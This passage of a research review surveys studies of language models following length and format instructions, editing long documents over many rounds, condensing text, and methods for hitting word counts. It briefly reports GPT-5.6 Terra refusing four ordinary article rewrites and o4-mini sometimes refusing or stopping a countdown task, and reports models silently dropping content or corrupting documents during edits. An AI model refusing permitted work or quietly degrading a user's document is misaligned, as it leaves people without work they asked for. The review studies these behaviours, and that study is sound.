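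GPT-4o compared the answers side by side and rated the restricted ones between 17% (Mistral 7B) and 48% (Qwen2.5 7B) less comprehensive. LLM judges often favor longer answers, so the researchers ran two more checks. Ten people rated answers from three of the models without knowing which were restricted, and their comprehensiveness ratings were 17% to 47% lower for the restricted answers. In a smaller sample, only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers also appeared in the restricted ones. Both checks confirmed the loss, although the second didn't count new claims in the restricted answers.

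Banning bullet points, the restriction document writers are most likely to use, did less harm, reducing comprehensiveness by 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, 18% for Qwen2.5 and 3% for Mistral. Telling Qwen2.5 to skip its opening pleasantries cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. Users may not notice such losses. When a judge saw Llama's restricted answers on their own, it scored them only 3.5% lower on average, compared with 23% lower when it saw both versions.

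The researchers then tried writing in two steps, with the model answering freely and then rewriting its answer to obey the ban. The table shows the average length of the answers as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

| Model | Ban in the original request | Free answer, then rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Because the models could write longer answers without commas or "the", Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to plan a full answer when the ban comes with the question. However, the test used only ten questions and two bans, and it measured length, not quality. The rewriting prompt also told the model to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original request did not, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction. Adding it to the one-step request would have been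 an easy check.

Their other evidence for a planning failure is that they could predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state before it wrote the first word. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if a ban reliably halves the length of an answer, detecting the ban is enough to predict the length. That would also explain why the predictions worked best for models whose answers shrank most.

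Fine-tuning or preference training is a likely source of the problem. Base models showed only small and inconsistent effects, although their unrestricted answers were already worse and had less room to decline. Goldstein and colleagues saw a similar collapse during training when they rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for passing automatic format checks. Its median answer fell from 114 words to 28.5 and eventually to 18. This didn't happen when the reward also covered content.

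Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a leading model from 2026. The largest models in it were Llama 3.3 70B and probably GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Larger models didn't do better. The 70-billion version of Llama lost 35%, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o mini lost 31%. The LIFT results are somewhat reassuring about newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on section instructions, where much of the score depended on covering the required content, so format instructions didn't make it drop that content. But those requests spelled out what each section had to include, which a short question with a ban attached does not. I'd guess the effect is smaller in current models.

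### Telling the causes apart

A broken format instruction looks the same on the page whatever the cause, but different causes need different remedies. The model may have missed the instruction or given priority to something else. If the model fails to plan, it may instead follow the instruction but lose content.

| Failure | Test | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Ask the model to restate its instructions | It leaves the instruction out or gets it wrong |
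| Ranking | Give the instruction alone, then with an opposing one, in the same message and in separate ones | It follows the instruction alone but drops it in the conflict |
| Planning | Let the model write freely, then rewrite | The rewrite obeys the instruction and keeps the content |

The first test is the least conclusive. Kruthof's models had access to the brief when they restated it, so a correct answer shows that they could find the requirements when asked, not that they took them into account while writing. A wrong answer would be stronger evidence, but the models almost never gave one.

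A model may also pass all three tests and still break an instruction occasionally, because each added instruction is another chance for error. Gao and colleagues' comparison of separate and combined instructions can detect this, because it measures how often the model breaks each instruction when it is given alone. No study has yet run all of these tests on the same model and the same requests, so the share of broken format instructions due to each cause is unknown.

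## Studies of editing and condensing long documents

A model editing a document has to work from an existing text, unlike one writing from a short request. It has to follow the instruction, often reach a stated length, and leave everything else alone, and these demands can conflict. For example, a model asked to cut a report by a third has to keep everything the reader needs, but requests seldom specify what that is.

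A full rewrite also risks unwanted changes, because the model has to regenerate even the sentences that should stay the same. Suppose a model reproduces each sentence correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. In a 300-sentence report, the chance of at least one unwanted change is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. For a targeted edit in which the model writes only five sentences, the chance is about 0.5%.

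### Twenty edits to one document

In practice the errors are less evenly spread. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 lines of work, including accounting, crystallography, fiction, recipes and Python programming. The documents are real, taken from the web, and 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each comes with five to ten editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

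Long edits are hard to grade because there is usually no single correct result to compare them with. DELEGATE-52 avoids this problem by pairing every edit with its reverse. For example, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. It does each edit in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original.

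A full run has ten round trips, or 20 edits. After each round trip, a program compares the result with the original:

reconstruction score after k edits = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

The score runs from 0 to 100. Each line of work has its own scoring program, which extracts the content and compares that rather than the wording. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

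| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about 50%. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had equal scores after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

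The losses slow down but don't stop. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost 3.2% in every round trip, as it did in the first, its final score would have been 72 instead of 81. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits, even though it was repeating tasks it had already done.

Most individual documents came through some round trips almost intact and then lost a lot in one, a pattern these averages don't show. Laban and colleagues call a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip a critical failure, and such drops account for at least 80% of every model's total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. About one in seven GPT-5.4 runs had a critical failure in the first round trip.

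Weaker models mostly damaged documents by leaving content out, while the strongest mostly kept the content but introduced errors, which a word count won't reveal.

### Which documents and edits fare worst

Python was the only domain where most models, 17 of the 19, scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on program-like or repetitive text and worse on prose such as fiction and recipes. Laban and colleagues suggest that models are strongest where developers can check answers automatically during training, as they can with code.

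Longer documents suffered more, although the effect was hard to see at first. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores by document size.

| Tokens in the document | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

*Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with copying from long texts. Models use a mechanism called attention to look up earlier tokens. The paper proves that if a model's weights stay within fixed limits, attention can't single out one position to copy from once the text exceeds some length. The proof concerns lookup by position and doesn't give the length at which copying breaks down. The Python results show that copying can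 still work at a few thousand tokens.

In single round trips by GPT-5.2, tasks that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into classes, did more damage than local changes, so asking for a few corrections is probably less risky than these scores imply. When Laban and colleagues removed irrelevant files from the prompt, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8.

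### Tools, and what the score leaves out

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, even though tools could let a model change one passage without spoiling the rest. Their final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell by about 3.

This is weak evidence against targeted edits, because the models often didn't make any. Running code was the obvious way to change part of a file, but GPT-4.1 relied on it for only 10% of tasks and GPT-5.4 for 45%. Otherwise, they mostly wrote the files out themselves. The tools also doubled the amount of text GPT-5.4 had to read and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4.1. Many tasks also required reorganizing so much of the document that few passages could have stayed as they were.

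Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the discussion of the paper in May 2026, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall ability. It notes that the study used a simple tool setup, while commercial systems often add checks, specialized tools and human oversight. These are fair reasons not to treat the 25% as a forecast for an ordinary user, who would rarely let 20 major edits run without looking at the document. The reply doesn't show how much of the loss the safeguards would prevent.

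The benchmark measures whether content is preserved, not whether the document has the right length or style. Its programs deliberately ignore differences in formatting and wording that don't affect the meaning, so a model could add unrequested headings without losing points. A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100, although Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting the edits.

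Scores for models released since the study don't seem to be public. The newest GPT model in the study, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, scored 71.5, while a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier scored 14.7, so current models probably lose less.

### Condensing to a stated length

DELEGATE-52 counts any lost content as an error, but condensing a document requires removing some of it. A useful test of condensing has to measure both the length of the result and what content it keeps. LIFEBench measured only length, and most models did worst on its summary tasks.

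Petrov and colleagues were developing a way to compress text inside a model and wanted to compare it with simply asking Gemini for a shorter version. Their prompt gave a percentage and the current and desired character counts, and asked for a result within 10 characters of the desired count. The targets ranged from half the original length to a tenth, and down to a fiftieth for fairy tales.

Gemini couldn't hit the targets exactly, and the lengths varied from passage to passage. But its average compression was close to what the prompt asked for, so these results don't show a general tendency to cut too little. Telling the model how long the source was may have helped, and few users do that.

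Gemini then answered questions about each passage using only the condensed version, and a Gemini model with access to the full passage graded the answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Source text (average length in tokens) | Cut to a half | Cut to a fifth | Cut to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (163) | 9% | 18% | 32% |
| English exam passages (350) | 21% | 23% | 29% |
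| Book and film summaries (732) | 16% | 26% | 41% |
| Fairy tales (3,475) | 52% | 58% | 61% |

There is no score for Gemini on the full passages, so it is unclear how much the first halving affected errors. Further cuts clearly removed information needed to answer the questions. Errors on Wikipedia paragraphs more than tripled as the text went from half its original length to a tenth. Errors on the exam passages rose much less, perhaps because those questions were multiple choice and easier to guess. The error rate reached 80% for fairy tales cut to a fiftieth of their length.

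The prompt told Gemini to put information density above everything else and to disregard readability, so the condensed passages weren't meant for people. A version that people could read comfortably would need more connecting words, leaving less room for facts at the same length. Most of the sources were also shorter than a page or two, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about condensing a report.

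### Fewer words, but longer ones

Shortening a text doesn't always reduce its reading time proportionally. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 500 news articles in its own words. It refused four, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites. They estimated each version's reading time with a small model trained on recordings of readers' eye movements.

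| | Original | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words per article | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites had 2.7% fewer words on average but saved only 1.2% of the predicted reading time, because their words were longer and less common. The words were also easier to predict from context, which partly offset the extra time. The rewrites contained an estimated 3% more letters than the originals, based on word count multiplied by letters per word. So a text can meet a word limit and still take up as much space on the page.

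The more an article shrank, the more its predicted reading time per word tended to rise (a correlation of −0.46 between the change in word count and the change in time per word). Articles that were cut more also tended to end up with longer and rarer words. Some of this could be because cutting short, common words such as "of" and "the" raises the average length of the remaining words, even if the model never replaces a plain word with a difficult one.

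The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is well below the prediction model's typical error of about 15 milliseconds for a text. Averaging over 496 pairs would largely cancel random errors but not a consistent error on AI-written prose, and the prediction model was trained only on texts written before chat assistants. Cekini and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 Terra to keep all the substantive content and never asked it to shorten the text, so the same pattern may not hold when a user asks for half the length.

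### Full rewrites and targeted edits compared

The main argument for targeted edits is that a model can't change text it doesn't write. To test whether this makes a better editor, Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained two kinds of small model on the same editing examples for the same number of steps. One kind writes out the whole corrected text. The other, Reviser-Edit, starts with the draft in place and controls a cursor. At each step it inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the left or stops, so it doesn't have to rewrite unchanged text.

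The main test used 1,712 short tasks that asked for better grammar, a paraphrase or more neutral wording. Diab scored the results with SARI, which compares the words an editor adds, deletes and keeps with those in a reference edit. The cursor editor scored 7.2 points higher than the rewriter at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million, and it needed a third as many steps. Results on other measures were mixed, including for the larger pair.

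| Measure | Full rewriter | Cursor editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result identical to the reference edit | 7.5% | 14.1% |
| Grammar correction (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fluency correction (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Already corrected text left unchanged, main test set | 48% | 33% |
| Already corrected text left unchanged, second test set | 26% | 4% |

The last two rows show that, surprisingly, when Diab gave the models text that already matched the reference, the cursor editor was more likely to change it. Although it could simply leave text alone, it didn't learn when to do so. Its edits were local, but many were unnecessary.

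The cursor editor's SARI lead came from the requests for neutral wording, where the rewriter changed words it should have kept. Returning the text unchanged would have scored 69.1 on those tasks, slightly above the cursor editor's 68.7, so part of the cursor editor's advantage came from making fewer changes. CoEdIT-large, a public model with 770 million parameters that rewrites the text in full, scored higher than either of Diab's designs, although it had different training and more than twice as many parameters.

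Training a model to make precise edits may matter as much as whether it outputs the whole text or only the changes. In *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built over 30,000 editing tasks from Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, program code and database files, and used them to train models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, called FineEdit. These models still write out the whole edited text, so the study tests whether training can make a full rewrite change only what it should. It doesn't compare full rewrites with targeted edits.

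The best FineEdit model scored 0.92 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference version. The model it started from scored 0.45, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.83. On Wikipedia articles, the closest of the four categories to an ordinary document, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 without any special training, while FineEdit scored 0.85. FineEdit's overall lead came from the more technical material.

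FineEdit also had an advantage because it was trained on 90% of the collection and tested on the rest, so it could learn the editing patterns of the language model that had produced the reference edits. BLEU scores can also stay high despite small but serious errors, since a long passage with one changed date still matches the reference in nearly every word sequence.

Neither study settles the question for long documents or large models. Diab trained only models of up to 300 million parameters and tested them mostly on sentences and short passages, while Zeng and colleagues compared FineEdit with models that are now old. Targeted edits still limit a document's exposure to unintended changes, because the program that applies them leaves the other passages exactly as they were. It remains unclear how well a large model chooses which passages to edit and writes the replacements.

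### Changing too little or too much

A model can also edit one sentence at a time and use the rest of the document only for reference. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this on English-to-Korean machine translations in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* Each model corrected every sentence twice, once with only the sentence and its English source, and once with the full English document and its translation added to the prompt.

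As the documents got longer, adding them led to less extra editing by GPT-4o mini but more by Llama 3 8B. Kim and Kim measured editing as a rate, roughly the number of word changes per 100 words. Adding the documents raised GPT-4o mini's rate by 2.35 points for short documents and 1.24 for long ones, and the model often returned the draft translation unchanged. For Llama 3 8B, the increase went from 34 points to 52.

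Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o mini's corrections of 886 sentences at least as highly as those made by people, so its restraint wasn't clearly a fault. Giving the model the full document made no significant difference to the ranking. Kim and Kim see this as a failure to use the context, since a good editor would consult the rest of the document to settle an ambiguous word or match the tone.

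Some of the heavy editing was plainly harmful. The headline "A final push for female equality", for example, became two sentences about a World Bank strategy, with details taken from elsewhere in the document. Llama 3 8B rewrote sentences this drastically much more often when the prompt included the document than when it didn't, but the document's length made little difference. Extra text in the prompt led to errors, as the unneeded files did in DELEGATE-52.

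Some of Llama 3 8B's errors may come from an unfamiliar language or a document that didn't fit. Meta doesn't list Korean among the model's supported languages, and the model can take in only about 8,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini's prompts with the full documents averaged nearly 16,000. A larger model with a longer limit wouldn't necessarily have these problems.

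## Trials of methods for hitting a requested length

A model may miss a requested length because it miscounts its words, because training has made it tend to write a certain amount, or both. Researchers have tried giving the model an accurate count as it writes, which needs no training, and training it to follow length instructions. Both approaches have cut the error substantially, although most tests used small models and short texts.

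### Pausing to count at the end of each sentence

People who write to a word limit usually check the counter in their text editor. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, gave models similar help. Their prompt states the target and explains that a tool will report the length so far. The writing then goes in a loop:

1. The model writes until it reaches the end of a sentence, where the software pauses it.
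2. A program counts the words written so far.
3. The software adds a short tag containing that number to the text.
4. The model resumes writing until the end of the next sentence.

The tag can influence what the model writes next and when it stops, but nothing forces the model to use the number or to stop at the target.

The researchers tested this on summaries of US government reports, with targets from 100 to 400 words. Each table cell gives the result with a target alone, then with counts added.

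| Model | Average error in words | Within ten words of the target | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.6 → 21.2 | 6% → 48% | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.7 → 32.0 | 8% → 39% | 4.95 → 4.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 → 16.2 | 14% → 43% | 4.81 → 4.72 |

The targets averaged 250 words, so Qwen3 8B's error fell from about a quarter of the requested length to less than a tenth. Quality scores hardly changed, but they came from an LLM judge that had already given the ordinary summaries almost full marks, so small losses could have gone undetected.

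The method also works for sentence counts. Qwen3 8B hit the exact number of sentences 79% of the time with counts and 36% without. The method was less reliable for tokens. More of Qwen3 4B's summaries came within ten tokens of the target, but its average error rose slightly, from 58 to 61, so some others must have missed by more than before.

The results were weaker on general questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Counts raised the share of Qwen3 8B's answers within ten words of the target from 15% to 56%, but quality, scored on a different scale, fell from 8.06 to 7.50. With targets in tokens, quality fell from 7.83 to 6.78. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes made the answer worse in order to reach the target. This is probably because a long government report always has more detail to add, while a simple question may not take 400 words to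 answer.

Further training fixed most of this. The researchers had the model answer about 10,000 questions with random length targets, then changed each target to roughly match the length of the model's answer. They inserted a count after every sentence and trained the model on the results, so in every example the count ended near the target. Quality returned to 8.07, and 54% of answers were within ten words of the target. The same training without counts also kept quality up, but only 25% of answers were within ten words.

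This method requires control of the software that runs the model, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let anyone insert text into a half-written answer. The pauses can also slow down a service that handles many requests at once. The longest target tested was 400 words, well short of the lengths at which models miss by the most.

### Counts in the middle of sentences

*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, MarkerGen, which inserts word counts even in the middle of a sentence. The model makes a plan, writes a draft with little emphasis on length, and then rewrites the draft while a program inserts the counts. The gap between counts halves each time as the text approaches the target. For a 200-word text, the counts come after 100 words, 150, 175 and so on, so the model gets few interruptions early on and frequent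 updates near the end. The average error was 5.6%, compared with 18.3% for models that planned and wrote without counts.

Xiao and colleagues built their own version of MarkerGen and got worse results. On the government reports, Qwen3 8B missed by 42 words on average, twice as many as with sentence-end counts. With Llama 3.1 8B, more summaries came within ten words than with sentence-end counts (55%), but quality fell from 4.81 to 3.54. They blame the interrupted sentences and mistakes carried over from one stage to the next. MarkerGen also used about five times as many tokens. The original may do better, since a rival team built the version tested here.

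A model can also keep count in its own output, which works in an ordinary chat window. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) has the model put a numbered marker before every word, counting down from the target to zero. Each number follows from the one before, so the model never has to add up a total. On a set of general requests, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 74.9% of the time, up from 9.7%, but its quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When it wrote an unconstrained draft before the countdown version, the quality score rose to 5.33 and 66.9% of answers had the exact length.

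The countdown sometimes fails badly. With it, Qwen3 8B hit the exact length 41% of the time, up from 2%, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. A countdown therefore needs a separate check of the final length.

In a gentler version, the model numbers the words of a draft, then rewrites the same words as a normal paragraph. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) tested this and a related prompt on six models and found an improvement in four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average length error fell to 8.8%, from about 14% with the best ordinary prompt. The models summarized only one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other texts.

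### Models that get the right count and still miss

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a program tell the model, after a full draft, how many words it had written and how many to add or remove. The model could revise up to eight times. To succeed, a text needed exactly the requested number of words and had to keep certain words or phrases. The table shows how often some of the 19 models succeeded.

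| Model | Success within eight revisions |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% |

A word counter and a few revisions almost eliminate length errors for the best models on this kind of task. Other models still miss the requested length even when told exactly how far off they are. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than a Qwen model four times as large.

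When different models revised identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% to 85% of the time, while the three models it was compared with succeeded 8% to 34% of the time, so better first drafts don't explain its advantage either.

To see what went wrong, Jiang and colleagues gave models fixed drafts and varied the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. When asked for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically returned text of the same length. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

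Qwen3 8B's 9.6% isn't directly comparable with the 48% it achieved with counts at sentence ends, because the first test required the exact number of words and the second allowed a margin of ten words, which is close enough for most documents.

### Training on preferences with a length limit

The alternative to supplying a count is to change the model. An early method, from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, adds length limits to the pairs of answers used in preference training. Suppose people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. The method makes two new training pairs from that choice:

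- With a limit of 210 words added to the request, both answers comply and the 200-word answer still wins.
- With a limit of 150 words, the 200-word answer breaks the limit and the 120-word answer wins.

The better answer now depends on the request. Reward debiasing, by contrast, weakens the link between length and score whatever the user asked for.

The study tested this on 802 general requests, limiting each answer to the length of the shortest one from three strong models of the time, which made the limits fairly tight. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time. A Llama 2 70B model with ordinary preference training exceeded it 65.8% of the time, and one also trained on the new pairs exceeded it 7.1% of the time. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the ordinary model exceeded them almost every time, while the model trained on the new pairs did so in fewer than 10% of answers.

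When the request set no limit, the two models wrote about the same amount, averaging 211 and 220 words. The training had taught the model to obey a limit without shortening its usual responses. The study tested only maximum lengths, all worded the same way, so it doesn't show whether the method works for exact or minimum lengths.

### LARFT

*LARFT*, from March 2026, trains models to hit exact lengths. The model writes several answers to a request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is one minus the relative error, with a floor of zero:

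reward = max(0, 1 − |actual length − requested length| / requested length)

If a user requests 400 words, a 400-word answer scores 1, answers of 300 and 500 words both score 0.75, and answers of 800 words or more score 0. Singhal and colleagues used almost the same formula to reward length alone, but here the user's request sets the target, so the model has to follow the instruction to score well.

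LARFT adds a second training task, in which the model learns to answer correctly when asked how many words are in a text it has just written. The task's weight is highest at the start of training and gradually falls to zero.

The training used 8,732 requests with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The table shows LIFEBench length scores for the study's four models, excluding targets above 4,000 words.

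| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

LARFT raised scores by an average of 20.9 points across three length benchmarks. On average, about two-thirds of the improvement came from the length reward and a third from adding the counting task. Fine-tuning on example answers, the more traditional approach, lowered all four models' LIFEBench scores.

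Scores on four tests of general ability fell by an average of 1.45 points, but the change varied by model. Qwen2.5 7B gained slightly overall, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 points on school mathematics problems and 4.5 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that programs can check. Training only on length can evidently make a model worse at following other instructions. The reward also does not depend on content, and the researchers had to discard excessively repetitive answers.

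### Is a verifier necessary?

LARFT relies on a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer meets the instruction. Results from October 2026 suggest that an LLM judge can do nearly as well for instruction following in general. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the training of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss public institutions. They compared several ways of further training the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Multi-IF, the second benchmark in the table, tests instruction following over several turns.

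| Further training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Preference training on a fixed set of answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Preference training on the model's own new answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Training with verifiers | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Verifiers, then preference training on new answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

In the third row, the model wrote several new answers to each request, and a judge picked the best and worst on helpfulness alone. No program checked whether the answers followed the instructions. In the verifier training, the model even had the advantage of practicing on the kinds of instructions that IFEval tests. Preference training on a fixed set of older answers did much less, so which answers the model trains on seems to matter at least as much as who or what judges them.

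These scores cover many kinds of instruction, so they don't measure how well either method teaches a model to hit a word count. Verifiers remain the obvious choice for exact lengths, because a judge that can't count reliably is poor at telling a 380-word text from a 420-word one.

In the larger Apertus model, too, default answer length was separate from how well the model followed instructions. Preference training after the verifier stage raised its average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens, while its scores on both benchmarks stayed within one point.

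### What the remedies suggest about the cause

Accurate counts removed about two-thirds of Qwen3 8B's error on the government reports and about half of Llama 3.1 8B's. Those figures may overstate the share of the error due to miscounting, because a count could also help a model overcome a habit. If a model tends to write 350 words whatever the request, a tag showing that it has already reached 200 may make it stop, even if it could have counted correctly without the tag. Each tag is also a reminder that length matters.

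One MarkerGen experiment suggests that the accuracy of the inserted counts matters, and that their main benefit isn't reminding the model about length. Yuan and colleagues removed the counting program and had Qwen2.5 32B insert the counts itself. Its length error ranged from 16% to 35%, depending on how far apart the counts were, compared with about 4% to 5% when the program supplied them. With no counts, the error was 8.7%, although that figure comes from picking the best of several attempts. The experiment tested one model on one set of short answers.

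A second piece of evidence for miscounting is that Llama 3.1 8B estimated the length of its own summaries much better in words than in tokens. Without help, it also came closer to word targets, missing them by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens for token targets.

Miscounting alone doesn't explain other results. Many of the models in the revision experiment had an exact count and still couldn't correct their drafts. Even with a count after every sentence, Qwen3 8B missed by 21 words on average. Having to finish a sentence explains little of that error, because if sentences were 20 words long, stopping at the sentence end nearest the target would miss by only about 5 words on average.

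LARFT also tried teaching the models to count without rewarding them for hitting the target length. This barely changed how well they followed length instructions. Llama 3.2 3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5 3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. Once the length reward was added, these models improved about 4 points more on average than models that had never practiced counting, so learning to count seems to help only when a model also learns to use the count.

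Models' internal values contain some information about how long their answers will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) applied a simple formula to these values to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the prediction was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Shifting the values in the direction the formula had found made the answers longer or shorter. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) also changed output length, by scaling a few internal units, without making the text less informative.

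An internal estimate that is off by 37 tokens is too rough for hitting an exact word count, which fits the miscounting explanation. But it also shows that models have some expectation of an answer's length, and a learned habit could work through it. We can't tell from the estimate whether it reflects a habit or a sensible judgment of how much a problem needs.

A sharper test would be to give the model deliberately wrong counts. If the tags overstated the length by 20% and the model relied on them completely, its texts would come out about 17% too short. If the model had a strong tendency to write at its usual length, its texts would end up closer to that length instead.

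## How to write the request and divide the work

Most people can change their request to a model, but they can't retrain it or insert word counts into a half-written answer. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) can also change a few settings. Researchers have tested some of the usual advice on requests and settings. Model makers recommend more of it, usually without publishing figures, and the rest is only plausible.

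### Settings that affect length

A help page from OpenAI lists token caps, a verbosity setting and stop sequences among the ways to control length. Anthropic's models have an effort setting, which developers sometimes lower hoping for shorter answers.

| Setting | What it changes | What it doesn't guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token cap | The point at which the software cuts the model off | A finished text |
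| Stop sequence | Ends the answer when the model writes a chosen string | That the string comes at a sensible point |
| Verbosity (OpenAI) | The level of detail the model aims for | Any particular length |
| Effort (Anthropic) | How much the model thinks | A shorter visible answer |

A token cap can cut off a document that would have fit on its own. With Claude Fable 5.1, thinking and the reply count towards the same cap, according to Anthropic's prompting guide, *Claude Fable 5.1 提示指南*. At the two highest effort settings, the model may draft most of a long document while thinking and then write it out again in the reply.

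GPT-5.5's verbosity setting defaults to medium, and OpenAI suggests starting with low for concise answers. Agno's *Responses Verbosity Control*, documentation for a third-party developer tool, describes the setting as a request for a level of detail, not a hard limit. In a forum thread, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that low had no effect with reasoning turned off. The thread also includes a line that the model supposedly receives, which asks for verbosity on a scale of 1 to 10, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. If that is accurate, the setting is just another instruction that a model can follow imperfectly.

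Lowering the effort setting can reduce thinking without reliably shortening the answer, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5's answers run longer than those of earlier Opus models, and in safety tests with several turns, Anthropic found them longer and more detailed than desirable. The company recommends a short instruction to be brief, repeated near the end if the system prompt is long. For documents, it suggests a separate instruction to cover the substance but "not pad with filler sections, redundant summaries, or boilerplate". Anthropic calls the short instruction effective but gives no measurements.

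### Default styles set by the maker

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the system prompt for Claude's website and phone apps. The prompt tells the model to keep answers brief, use as little formatting as clarity allows, and give a high-level summary when asked for an explanation unless the user specifically wants depth. It also tells the model to always obey explicit requests to avoid bullet points, headings or bold. Someone who wants a thorough report from the app should therefore ask for depth explicitly, although nobody seems to have tested how much difference this makes.

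In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared this prompt with the previous version and found that the brevity rule was new. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, and some of the text the apps send to the model is also unpublished. The same request can therefore produce different styles in different products, even with the same model.

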